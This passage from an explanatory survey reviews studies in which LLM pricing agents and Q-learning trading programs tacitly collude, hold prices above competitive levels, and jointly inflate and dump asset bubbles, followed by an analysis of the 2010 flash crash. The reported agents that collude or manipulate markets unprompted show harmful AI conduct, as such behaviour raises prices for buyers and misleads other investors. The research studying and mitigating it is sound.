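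Prices were above the competitive level under both versions. Over the last 50 periods they averaged 1.69 under P2, about halfway between the one-shot and monopoly prices. Under P1 they were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The reminder in P2 added no new information, since agents with either version answered yes 20 times out of 20 when Fish and colleagues asked whether pricing below the competitor would sell more.

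In the latest version of the study (August 2026), Fish and colleagues also report P1 markets with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The average price was 1.79, but the average profit was only 43% of the way from the one-shot to the monopoly level. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, that figure would have been 89%, so prices must have differed a lot between markets or between the two sellers.

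Other models may compete harder. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. P1 again led to higher prices than P2. Markets ended above the one-shot price 76% of the time under P1 but only 29% of the time under P2, and the average price under P2 was below the one-shot price.

### Fear of price wars

The GPT-4 agents used the phrase "price war" in only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans. They used it more often under P1 than under P2, and nearly always in a sentence about avoiding one. But an agent's written plan may not be the reason for its price, so Fish and colleagues changed the plans to test whether the prices would change too.

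The researchers reset a finished market to one of its early periods, deleted one agent's notes, inserted a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and asked the agent for a new price. Over 3,024 trials, the new price was on average 0.039 higher than the original. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting the competitor instead, the price was 0.038 lower. Deleting the notes may have had its own effect, but the researchers deleted them in both cases, so the difference of 0.077 must come from the inserted sentences.

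Concern about price wars therefore raises prices. It is harder to tell how much of the total markup over the one-shot price it explains, since even the P2 agents charged 0.22 more than that price.

The agents hardly punished price cuts. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on the two sellers' previous prices. Under P1, if the competitor's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's next price was only about 0.01 lower. If the competitor kept its price there, the agent's price would eventually fall by about 0.02. The reaction was even weaker under P2.

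This response is too weak to deter undercutting. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.58. By the P1 estimate, the other would end up at about 1.74, and the first seller's profit would rise from 0.323 to 0.339 per period. Q-learning sellers reacted to the same cut by lowering their price to about 1.54, which made the cut unprofitable. The GPT-4 estimate comes from ordinary price movements, and the agents might react more strongly to a large, sudden cut. Still, fear of a price war can keep prices high even if neither seller would start one.

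This fear may also explain why an attempt to make the agents less patient failed. Fish and colleagues added a sentence to P2 telling the agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which in theory makes collusion harder. The average price stayed at 1.69. The agents mentioned price wars in their plans 1.7 times as often as before, perhaps because the new sentence drew attention to the future.

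### Patience, data and the number of sellers

In most of these markets, both sellers had the same language model, goal and data. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied these features one at a time. They began with a theoretical model like the earlier one, in which cheating ends the high prices forever, but in their version a seller may fail to notice that its rival has cheated.

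Write C for a seller's profit when both charge the high price and N for its profit when both charge the one-shot price. D is its profit when it charges the one-shot price and its rival still charges the high one. Cheating gains D − C today. If the rival notices, which happens with probability ρ, cheating also costs C − N in every later period. Keeping to the high price is worthwhile only if d, which again measures patience, is at least:

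minimum d = (D − C) / [(D − C) + ρ × (C − N)]

In the two-price market from the previous section, D is 0.3679, C is 0.3375 and N is 0.2229. The minimum d is 0.21 if the rival always notices, 0.73 if it notices one time in ten, and 1 if it never does. Both sellers must meet the condition, so one impatient seller is enough to prevent collusion.

Keppo and colleagues then ran markets with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They told patient agents that d was 0.95 and impatient ones that it was 0. Each row of the table covers ten markets of up to 1,000 periods. The last column shows how far the price had moved from the one-shot level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%) for that number of sellers.

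| Sellers | Price | Position between one-shot and monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 73% |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 32% |
| Only one can see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 23% |
| One larger model, one smaller (14 billion parameters) | 1.78 | 67% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 24% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 7% |
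| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 100% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 42% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 26% |

Most differences between two sellers lowered the price, but a difference in model size hardly did. Prices never settled in the markets with Q-learners or five sellers. For these markets, the table shows the lowest price in the final period, so the average price was probably somewhat higher.

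The five sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study charged about 15% more than the one-shot price for their market. That price is 1.47 with two sellers, 1.37 with three, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion fails with five sellers because they compare the five sellers' price with 1.47 and find it only 3% higher. The three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for their market, 2.00, although they might have chosen it because it is a round number.

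The results match the direction of the theory better than its details. With one impatient seller, the theory predicts no collusion, but the price was still 1.62. With a d of 0.95, a high price should survive even if a seller notices only 2% of its rival's price cuts. A seller that cannot see its rival's price could notice that many from its own falling sales, yet unequal data lowered the price a great deal. In the one market that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the less informed agent stayed at 1.60 when its rival tried a higher price, and the rival then settled at 1.55. Undetected cheating cannot explain the result in that market, because the two sellers never coordinated on a high price.

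The researchers repeated some of these tests with GPT-5 Mini, using five markets per test. Two patient agents charged 2.31, far above the monopoly price. The price fell to 2.00 when one agent was impatient and to 2.09 when only one could see its rival's prices. The lower prices benefited buyers and may have benefited the sellers too. At a shared price of 2.31, each seller earns 0.239, hardly more than the one-shot profit of 0.223, while at 2.00 each earns 0.333, almost the monopoly profit.

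### Which models raise prices and which profit

*Who Leads and Who Collects*, by Jun Yeong Lee, tested models from four companies in markets with four sellers, where the one-shot price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee used the cheapest versions (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash) with as little reasoning as each company allowed. Lee ran each combination in the table 20 times, for 200 periods each, and counted a market as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 periods.

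| Sellers | Average profit gain | Average price | Settled markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
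| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

Prices can be high even when the profit gain is low. In GPT's single-model markets, prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly price that many customers bought nothing. Four of the 20 Gemini markets similarly settled at a price of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the one-shot profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

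Gemini raised market prices mainly by starting high. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, regardless of their competitors. Prices usually fell for about 30 periods, and then these two models almost stopped changing them. Markets with Gemini started at higher prices and tended to settle at higher ones.

The high price mostly benefited Gemini's competitors. In the markets it shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The slightly lower price gave the DeepSeek sellers a profit gain of 87%, compared with 59% for Gemini. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order when all four models competed, but Claude was in fact slightly ahead of DeepSeek there.

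Fish and colleagues had seen a similar pattern, in which a P1 agent charged more than a competing P2 agent and earned less. Keppo and colleagues illustrate different model sizes with a market in which they call the larger model the leader, but it ended up charging 1.75 while the smaller one charged 1.80. The larger model therefore probably earned more.

Gemini and Claude rarely punished competitors who undercut them. After period 30, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. If three sellers keep charging the monopoly price of 2.05, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50. The high prices were therefore probably not an equilibrium, and a seller designed to exploit them could have made a large profit.

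Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Pairings that included Gemini had higher profit gains than the average of the two models' single-model markets, and the other pairings had lower ones. None of these differences is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The evidence that mixing reduced collusion is stronger for the market with all four models, where the profit gain was 2%.

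### What the sellers can see

Two sellers that run the same model can still behave differently if their owners give it different data. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) started with agents much like those of Fish and colleagues, which set prices close to the monopoly level. It then changed one part of the set-up at a time, with five runs for each version.

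Asking the agent for a list of prices with probabilities, instead of a single price, made little difference. Hiding the competitor's prices roughly halved the gap between the price and its one-shot level, as did replacing the full price history with a summary. When the researchers combined all these changes and let the agent revise its prices only every 50 periods, the price ended 13% of the way from the one-shot level to the monopoly level.

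The contrast was even larger when the two sellers offered identical products, so that the cheaper one made every sale. Buyers received 15% of the total gains from trade with full histories and visible prices, compared with 95% with summaries, hidden prices and infrequent revisions.

Hiding prices works less well if only one seller uses the restricted set-up. Bichler and colleagues paired a Gemini 3 Flash agent that had the full history with one that received summaries. When both could see prices, the full-history agent charged the maximum of 0.36 in each of the last 100 periods. The summary agent matched that price in two-thirds of those periods, splitting the sales, and charged slightly less in the rest, making every sale. It earned about two-thirds of the profit. When the summary agent could not see its competitor's price, it still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable.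 The average price fell to 0.26, still about twice the competitive level, and the summary agent earned 71% of the profit. Each pairing ran only once, so the figures may not be typical.

Keppo and colleagues also found that agents charge less when they know less about their competitors. The two studies' results differ more on how the number of sellers affects collusion. Keppo and colleagues' four DeepSeek agents took 542 periods on average to settle at 1.63, while Lee's four Claude agents usually settled within 15 periods at a price between 1.75 and 2.25. A fourth seller therefore makes collusion harder for some models but has little effect on others.

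### Mixing models in product and share markets

Mixing models had a different effect in the share market of Saxena and colleagues, where most models were predictable on their own but a mixture of six was not. Lee's product markets were already unpredictable with a single model. The variance in profit gain between runs was about the same in the four-model market (0.22) as in the average single-model market (0.19). Combining all four models more clearly lowered the price.

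The two markets also differ in that a seller can gain by undercutting the other, whereas a forecaster in the share market earns most by staying close to the group. If one of two sellers charges 1.80, the other earns most in the current period by charging 1.61. If the first seller then responds in the same way, it charges 1.53, so each step cuts the gap to the one-shot price of 1.47 by more than half. One model that tends to undercut can therefore bring down the price of a product, but one that forecasts fundamental value can do little to stop a bubble and loses money if it tries.

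This comparison is tentative, because the studies used different models. Variety also does not always lower product prices, as Gemini's pairings suggest.

### Telling agents not to collude

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues instructed two patient GPT-5 Mini agents to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how. The average price over five markets fell from 2.31 (57% above the one-shot price) to 1.04 (29% below it). Since each unit cost 1 to make, the sellers earned about a tenth of the profit they would have made at the one-shot price. The instruction stopped the agents from colluding, but it also stopped them from charging normal competitive prices.

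Instructions have worked less well in other studies. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied pairs of sellers that choose how much to produce instead of setting prices. According to Lee, banning collusion in the prompt did not reduce it there, but outside enforcement did. Both studies included GPT-5 Mini, so the choice of model is unlikely to fully explain the difference. Garra found that a warning lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's prices, but not to the one-shot level.

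Garra also tried two remedies that changed the market itself. One deducted expected damages from the sellers' profits, as if a court might later make them pay for overcharging. Under P1, this brought prices close to the one-shot level. The other added a competitor that entered the market at random, and prices fell below the one-shot level for such a market. A firm would have much less control over a court or a new competitor than over a warning, which it could quietly delete if the warning cost it money. Keppo and colleagues doubt that regulators could check whether it had.

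## Reinforcement-learning speculators

Informed speculators would keep a share's price close to its fundamental value if they always bought below that value and sold above it. But they can also profit from an overpriced share if other traders are about to push its price higher. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated markets with learning programs as the informed speculators. Depending on the market and the learning method, the programs either traded so cautiously that prices reflected too little of what they knew, or inflated prices together and sold to trend-followers.

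### Buying ahead of trend-followers

Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed in 1990 that rational speculators can push prices away from fundamental value. Their market has three groups: trend-followers, who buy after the price has risen; passive investors, who compare the price with what the public knows about the share's value; and speculators, who learn good or bad news before everyone else.

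Suppose a share is worth 100. At date 1, speculators learn that it is really worth 110. At date 2, everyone learns this, and at date 3 the share pays out. Suppose also that for every guilder the price rises at date 1, trend-followers buy enough at date 2 to add half a guilder to the price:

price at date 2 = 110 + 0.5 × (price at date 1 − 100)

Without speculators, nothing happens at date 1, so there is no trend to follow and the price at date 2 is 110. With speculators, the price at date 1 rises until they can no longer gain by buying then and selling at date 2. This happens at 120, because the price at date 2 is then 110 + 0.5 × 20, which is also 120. The share is 10 guilders too expensive. At date 2, the speculators sell shares, including borrowed ones, to the trend-followers at 120 and profit when the share pays only 110.

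If the early news is unreliable, risk limits how much speculators buy, and the price continues to rise after they start. Suppose the news is right only half the time and the price rises to 106 at date 1. At date 2 it will be 113 if the news proves true and 103 if it proves false. Either way, the share will be 3 guilders too expensive. But the speculators expected an average price of 108, so they had good reason to pay 106.

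The share becomes more overpriced the more strongly trend-followers react. If the news is reliable and each guilder of price rise leads them to push the price up by another b guilders at the next date, the share ends up overpriced by 10 × b/(1 − b) guilders. This is about 1 guilder for b = 0.1, 10 for b = 0.5 and 40 for b = 0.8.

Speculators can also make some prices more accurate. Without them, the price at date 1 would be 100, which is 10 guilders too low. If b is below 0.5, their purchases bring that price closer to fundamental value, although they still cause overpricing at date 2. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives the same amplification for learning agents that trade with an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by a formula. That market can tip from one equilibrium to another, and the equilibrium that the agents learn depends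 on how they start.

### Two programs with private information

De Long and colleagues assumed that speculators already know how to trade. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) instead used Q-learning programs that had to learn by trial and error. Their market has no trend-followers. Each period, traders exchange a new asset that expires when the period ends, like an option on its last day. The asset's value varies around an average of 1 with a standard deviation of about 1, and only the speculators know it before trading.

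The speculators trade with three other groups:

- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts, for example because they need cash.
- Information-insensitive investors buy when the price is below 1 and sell when it is above 1, whatever the asset is worth in that period.
- A market maker sees only the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, and sets a price that balances the cost of holding unsold assets against the risk of pricing them wrongly.

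In the main simulations, information-insensitive investors react so strongly to the price that it is almost exactly 1 + (total orders)/500. Suppose the asset is worth 2 and there are no noise orders. Two speculators then face these choices:

| | Orders | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own current profit | 167 each | 1.67 | 55.6 each |
| Both act as a cartel | 125 each | 1.50 | 62.5 each |
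| One keeps to the cartel, the other trades more | 125 and 188 | 1.63 | 46.9 and 70.3 |

A cartel buys less because each purchase raises the price that both speculators pay. Either speculator could gain in the current period by buying more, just as either of two sellers who keep prices high could gain by undercutting the other.

Dou and colleagues measured the outcome with the index that Calvano and colleagues used, which is 0 for competitive profits and 1 for cartel profits. They varied the standard deviation of the noise orders from less than 0.01 to about 150. The average index was high when the noise was very low or very high, and lower in between.

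With a standard deviation of 0.1, the index averaged about 0.75. Profits were therefore about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel of two would raise them by only 12.5%. The effect on the price is larger. In the example above, an index of 0.75 corresponds to orders of about 146 each and a price of 1.58, which widens the gap between price and value by about a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.42.

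The programs needed a lot of practice. Each could distinguish 3,100 situations, defined by the last price, the last value and the current value, and chose from 15 order sizes. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, ending each session when no program had changed its strategy for a million periods. Sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, which at one period per second would be about 230 days to nearly 1,600 years.

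### Punishing a suspicious price

The programs cannot see each other's orders, but when there is little noise, the price reveals them. If the asset is worth 2 and the price is 1.63 instead of 1.50, someone has probably bought more than the cartel amount. Economists have known since the 1980s that firms can sustain collusion with a price-trigger strategy. Each firm holds back while the price stays within a certain range, and competes for a while if the price leaves that range.

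To test whether the programs had learned such a strategy, Dou and colleagues waited until the programs' behavior had settled, then added an unexpected noise order. The programs did not react to an order of 0.25% of a speculator's average order. They responded similarly to orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, with both trading more aggressively in the next period and, to a lesser extent, in the one after. When the researchers instead forced one program to trade more, it gained in that period, but both programs then traded aggressively and lost money.

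These responses closely match a theoretical price-trigger strategy, but Dou and colleagues chose the length, probability and threshold of its punishment to fit the simulations. The lack of response to the smallest order may also have a simpler explanation, because the programs record prices at only 31 levels and a tiny change usually leaves the recorded price the same. Stronger evidence comes from another experiment, in which the profit index fell to zero when the researchers removed the last price from the information the programs received.

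No program reasons about what its rival is doing. According to Dou and colleagues, the strategy develops in stages:

1. At first both programs choose orders mostly at random. Large orders earn the most against a random opponent, so both programs come to prefer them.
2. Once both place large orders all the time, the price moves strongly with the asset's value and profits fall. The estimates for large orders gradually decline.
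3. Occasional experiments show that small orders do better in situations where the last price moved only moderately. If both programs then place small orders, the next price also moves moderately, so the same situation returns and small orders keep earning well.
4. After a strong price movement, large orders still have the highest estimate. This produces the punishment.

Theory predicts that the strategy fails when noise hides the other speculator's orders, and it did fail in the simulations. It also fails when there are few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives, so speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid giving away what they know. As a result, the price contains too little information about their orders to show whether one of them has cheated.

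### Abandoning large orders after bad luck

When noise was high, the programs still earned more than they would have under competition, but they no longer punished a rival for placing a larger order. When the researchers forced one program to do so, it made an extra profit in that period and its rival did not respond. Dou and colleagues attribute the high profits to over-pruning, meaning that the programs give up on large orders too soon.

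If the noise orders have a standard deviation of 100, they typically move the price by 0.20. This changes the profit by 33 for a speculator buying 167 units and by 25 for one buying 125. Larger orders therefore have more variable profits.

Variable results matter because a program updates only the estimate for the order it has just placed. Suppose, ignoring later periods, that a large order earns 56 on average and a small one 55.5, and that the program starts with correct estimates and gives each new result a weight of 1%. If noise traders buy heavily at the same time, the large order might lose 11. Its estimate then falls to 0.99 × 56 − 0.01 × 11 = 55.3, which is below 55.5, so the program switches to small orders and stops collecting the results that would correct the mistake. If the large order instead earns 123 by luck, its estimate rises to 56.7. The program keeps placing large orders,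 and later results bring the estimate back towards 56.

Bad luck can therefore have a permanent effect, while the effect of good luck disappears. This affects large orders more because their results vary more, so the programs behave as if they disliked risk. A similar explanation attributes high product prices to too little exploration. Here, however, random exploration alone tried each order size more than a million times on average, so even much longer exploration may not solve the problem when results are very noisy.

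More noise in the market weakens collusion through price triggers but strengthens over-pruning. Less patient programs collude less through price triggers, but patience makes little difference to over-pruning. In an earlier version of the study (March 2025), Dou and colleagues also report that over-pruning increases when the programs give more weight to recent results.

A firm could exploit a rival that over-prunes. If the rival buys 125 units and never retaliates, a firm that buys 188 earns 70.3 instead of 62.5. The March version argues that no firm would adopt better software for this purpose, because its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would fall. But this arrangement has the same weakness as any other form of collusion, because a firm that expected a long lead over its rivals would still gain by upgrading, as the seller that switched to Exp3 did in den Boer and colleagues' test.

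### Who loses, and whether it is collusion

Both mechanisms make prices less informative, because smaller orders from informed speculators move the price less towards the asset's value. Dou and colleagues measure informativeness by dividing the variance of the speculators' orders by the variance of the noise orders. In the earlier example, a perfect cartel would place orders 25% smaller than competing speculators would, which would lower this measure by 44%. Collusion also reduced liquidity, the market's ability to absorb orders.

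The speculators' profits come from different groups depending on the amount of noise. The figures below are averages per period:

| Standard deviation of noise orders | Each speculator | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

Collusion causes only a small part of these losses. In the first row, two competing speculators would still have earned about 49 each from their better information, so collusion accounts for roughly 10 of the 108 that the other investors lost.

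In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was none. They define the term by behaviour instead. Traders collude if they earn more than competitive profits and each could gain in the short run by breaking the pattern at the others' expense. Over-pruning counts as collusion by this definition, but the label is misleading because over-pruning programs have no reason to fear a rival's response. A regulatory ban on punishing rivals would not affect these programs, which have merely failed to learn that larger orders are more profitable.

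### Planning a bubble together

In the market described so far, collusion makes the price react too little to the asset's value. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein, and Ji, 2026) describes a market where programs make the price react too much. This market contains trend-followers, a few informed speculators, and arbitrageurs with limited ability to trade against mispricing.

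The programs also use a different learning method. Unlike ordinary Q-learners, which mainly react to the results of past actions, they have a planning module that predicts how an action now will change the situations they face later. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's 2026 paper for a European Central Bank forum, shows that they learned to buy together when the asset's fundamental value rises, pushing the price well above it. Trend-followers buy in response, and the speculators then sell together as the price returns to fundamental value. They can also do the reverse, pushing the price too low and then buying back.

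In De Long and colleagues' model, speculators don't need to coordinate, because each is too small to affect the price and buys ahead of the trend. A few large speculators could earn more by acting together, but Dou identifies two obstacles to coordination.

One obstacle to speculators inflating a bubble together is time inconsistency, which means that a plan everyone wants at the start is no longer in each speculator's interest later. Suppose two speculators have pushed a share worth 110 up to 130 and have agreed to start selling in the next period. Whoever sells now receives close to 130, while the other has to sell as the price falls. Each therefore wants to sell before the agreed date. If both foresee this, neither has much reason to help inflate the price to begin with.

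The other obstacle is that punishment is weak. If one speculator leaves the buying to the others, no large bubble forms. The others could trade aggressively to reduce its profits, but without a bubble it has little profit to lose.

Speculators who expect to create many bubbles together can have a reason not to sell early. Suppose each earns 10 per bubble if they all sell together, while one who sells early earns 16. Without cooperation, each would earn 4 from ordinary trading over the same time. If one early sale ends cooperation for good, selling together is at least as profitable as selling early when a unit of profit from the next bubble is worth at least (16 − 10)/(16 − 4) = 0.5 today. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, this condition holds for bubbles that last 10 periods (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60) but not for those that last 20 (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). Longer bubbles are therefore harder to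 sustain, at least in this simple example.

The programs learned what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. Goldstein writes that these resemble the simpler price triggers but that sustaining a whole price path requires more. Such a rule could link the stages of a bubble, for example by having a program keep buying only if the price has risen as far as expected and sell at once if it has not. A speculator who bought too little or sold too early would then miss the rest of the current bubble and future ones.

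The programs adopted these strategies when feedback trading was strong. The formula from De Long and colleagues' market may explain why. With b = 0.1, news worth 10 guilders produces overpricing of only about 1 guilder, which leaves little profit for speculators to share, while with b = 0.8 it produces overpricing of 40 guilders. The limits on arbitrageurs also matter, because traders who could sell unlimited amounts of an overpriced share would stop its price from rising so far.

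These programs manipulated the market without being told to, unlike the influencers in Lopez-Lira's simulation. The results also suggest that more sophisticated learning can make a market less stable, as reasoning did with Qwen3-14B. But the planning programs inflated the price because they profited from both its rise and its fall, not because their forecasts were biased.

### One learning program among rational investors

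Higher volatility does not necessarily harm other investors. *Trading against Algorithms* (Banerjee and Szydlowski, 2025) points out that most simulations contain only algorithmic traders, so they cannot show how rational investors would respond to the algorithms. The paper models a market with one large Q-learner and many investors who understand how it trades, and solves the model mathematically instead of simulating it.

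The Q-learner keeps a single number, Q, which is its estimate of how much better buying is than selling. A good return raises Q and a bad one lowers it. The program's holdings range from −1 share, which means it has sold a borrowed share, to +1:

holdings = (1 − e^(−Q/β)) / (1 + e^(−Q/β))

β sets the scale of the response. With β = 1, holdings rise from 0 to 0.46 when Q goes from 0 to 1, but only from 0.91 to 0.96 when Q goes from 3 to 4. The program therefore reacts most strongly to news when Q is near 0, where neither buying nor selling is strongly favored.

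This creates a feedback loop. If the dividend rises unexpectedly, the share's return is high, so Q increases and the program buys, which raises the price further. But the higher price lowers later returns, so Q falls again and the program gradually sells. The program makes prices more volatile, especially when Q is near zero, and price rises tend to reverse. Volatility increases with the program's size and learning rate.

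Investors can nevertheless benefit if they trade to protect themselves against other risks. Suppose many investors want to sell the share short because their other income rises and falls with its dividend, while fewer want to buy it. The excess of sellers lowers the price, which makes buying profitable on average. The Q-learner learns to buy, which raises the price, so sellers receive more and the investors who wanted to buy pay more. Banerjee and Szydlowski find that investors' average welfare rises in this case, although the Q-learner also makes a profit. Investors gain further because they can predict the Q-learner's trades.

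The result depends on the Q-learner having no similar competitor to collude with. The investors in this model also know how it learns, and they would probably be less able to protect themselves against several programs that coordinated to create a bubble. The study still shows that volatility alone is a poor measure of harm, because banning the program would have reduced both volatility and average welfare.

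### Whether the simulations carry over to real markets

Researchers who experiment on people often worry that participants behave differently in a laboratory than in a real market. Goldstein argues that such concerns are unlikely to arise with AI agents, because "they do not know the difference between the two", and concludes that the results are quite credible for real markets. In slides for the same forum, Goldstein (2026) makes the weaker claim that these experiments are "less subject" to such concerns.

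The argument is sound for a Q-learner, which receives only a few numbers and cannot distinguish a simulation from a stock exchange. It does not extend to all AI agents, since some language models can recognise an experiment from its instructions. Even for a Q-learner, it removes only one possible difference between the laboratory and the real market, and the same program can learn different behaviour if the markets differ in other ways.

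In Dou and colleagues' experiments, collusion depended heavily on market conditions. Changing the amount of noise replaced one form of collusion with another, and hiding the last price eliminated collusion in a market with little noise. In that market, the noise orders were about a thousandth the size of the speculators' orders, so it is a poor model of a busy exchange. The asset's value also followed the same distribution for millions or billions of periods, which gave the programs more time to learn than they would have in a real market.

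Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often avoid the long learning period by training their programs in simulations first. But the programs then face unfamiliar opponents. When Calvano and colleagues' trained sellers met new opponents, they at first lost most of their extra profit. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues required all speculators to use the same algorithm with identical settings. They considered this helpful, but not necessary, for both kinds of collusion. They described the study as qualitative and as a "proof-of-concept demonstration", a more modest claim than Goldstein's.

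A simulation would provide better evidence if researchers ran the programs and settings that firms use in a market modelled on trading records. So far, as Goldstein notes, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. They therefore cannot repeat for financial markets what Assad and colleagues did for German petrol stations, which was to identify likely users of pricing software from changes in pricing behaviour.

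## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and later crashes

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, with no news to explain the fall. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index had lost about 9%. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examines what high-frequency traders, whose programs can trade within fractions of a second, did during the fall. It uses records of every trade in the futures market where the collapse began, including which accounts traded with one another. Regulators can see this information, but outside researchers usually cannot.

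### From the first sale to the recovery

The futures were E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each was worth about $55,000 that day. A mutual fund company wanted to sell E-minis to protect itself against a fall in the prices of shares it owned, since the seller gains when the index falls. It told a program to sell 75,000 contracts at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how little time the sale took.

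The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published an official report that Kirilenko and colleagues quote at length. It gives this sequence, in New York time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts to sell. High-frequency traders, other intermediaries and long-term investors buy. |
| 2:41 to 2:45 | High-frequency traders pass contracts rapidly among themselves. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts, but buy only about 200 more than they sell. |
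| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the number that morning. The exchange pauses trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back at its earlier price. |

The steepest part of the fall came just before the pause. Terrence Duffy (2010), who ran the exchange's parent company, told the US Senate that the price dropped 12.75 index points, more than 1%, in about half a second. Several traders had sold a combined 1,100 contracts, worth about $60 million. On a normal day the market handled that many every eleven seconds.

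The exchange paused trading because of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. One stop order can lower the price enough to trigger the next, so the exchange's computers check for such chains and pause trading if one would move the E-mini by more than six index points. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with a single-price auction, much like the call auctions described earlier.

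The price recovered even though the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell. Plenty of traders were therefore willing to buy at higher prices, but too few of them had orders in the market at 2:45:28.

Many individual shares kept falling after the futures began to recover. Stop orders from small investors reached markets with hardly any buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, so a share worth $40 at 2:40 might have sold for $16 or less.

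### How volume can speed up selling

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first thirteen minutes, or 2,700 a minute, even though its rule looks cautious. A seller who makes up only 9% of trading should have little effect on the price. In the three days before the crash, the market traded about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that pace the program would have sold some 530 a minute and needed more than two hours.

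The rule is flawed because volume measures how often contracts change hands, not how many people want to keep them. Suppose the program sells 100 contracts to a high-frequency trader, who sells them to a second, who sells them to a third, who sells them to a pension fund. Only 100 contracts have gone to a buyer who will hold them, but volume has risen by 400. The program then sells faster, as if the market could now absorb more sales.

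Write m for the number of contracts that change hands in total for each contract the program sells. In the example, m is 4. If all other trading amounts to 6,000 contracts a minute, then:

program's sales = 0.09 × volume in the previous minute

volume = 6,000 + m × program's sales

The table shows how many contracts the program sells in each minute.

| Minute | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
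| 1 | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| 2 | 589 | 783 | 1,123 |
| 3 | 593 | 892 | 1,753 |
| 4 | 593 | 942 | 2,433 |
| 5 | 593 | 964 | 3,168 |

Each extra contract sold in one minute adds 0.09 × m contracts to the next minute's sales. Sales therefore level off if m is below about 11 and keep growing if m is above that. A program that sold 500 contracts a minute regardless of volume could not have sped up like this, and one with a minimum price would have stopped selling during the fall.

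*High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014) describes the same loop, in which "hot potato" trading between intermediaries makes the program sell faster. According to the official figures, high-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about 49% of all volume. The whole market therefore traded some 55,000 contracts in that time, roughly 40 times the normal pace. If that had continued for a full minute, the rule would have required the program to sell about 20,000 contracts in the next minute.

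It is still uncertain how much the loop contributed. Trading was unusually heavy that day, and the records cannot show how much would have happened without the program. *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, a blog post, also objects that the regulators never explained the hot potato trading, which left high-frequency traders with 200 more contracts when they were supposedly desperate to get rid of them. They may have sold mostly to one another, which would have let each trader briefly reduce its own holdings without changing the group's total.

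### What the high-frequency traders did

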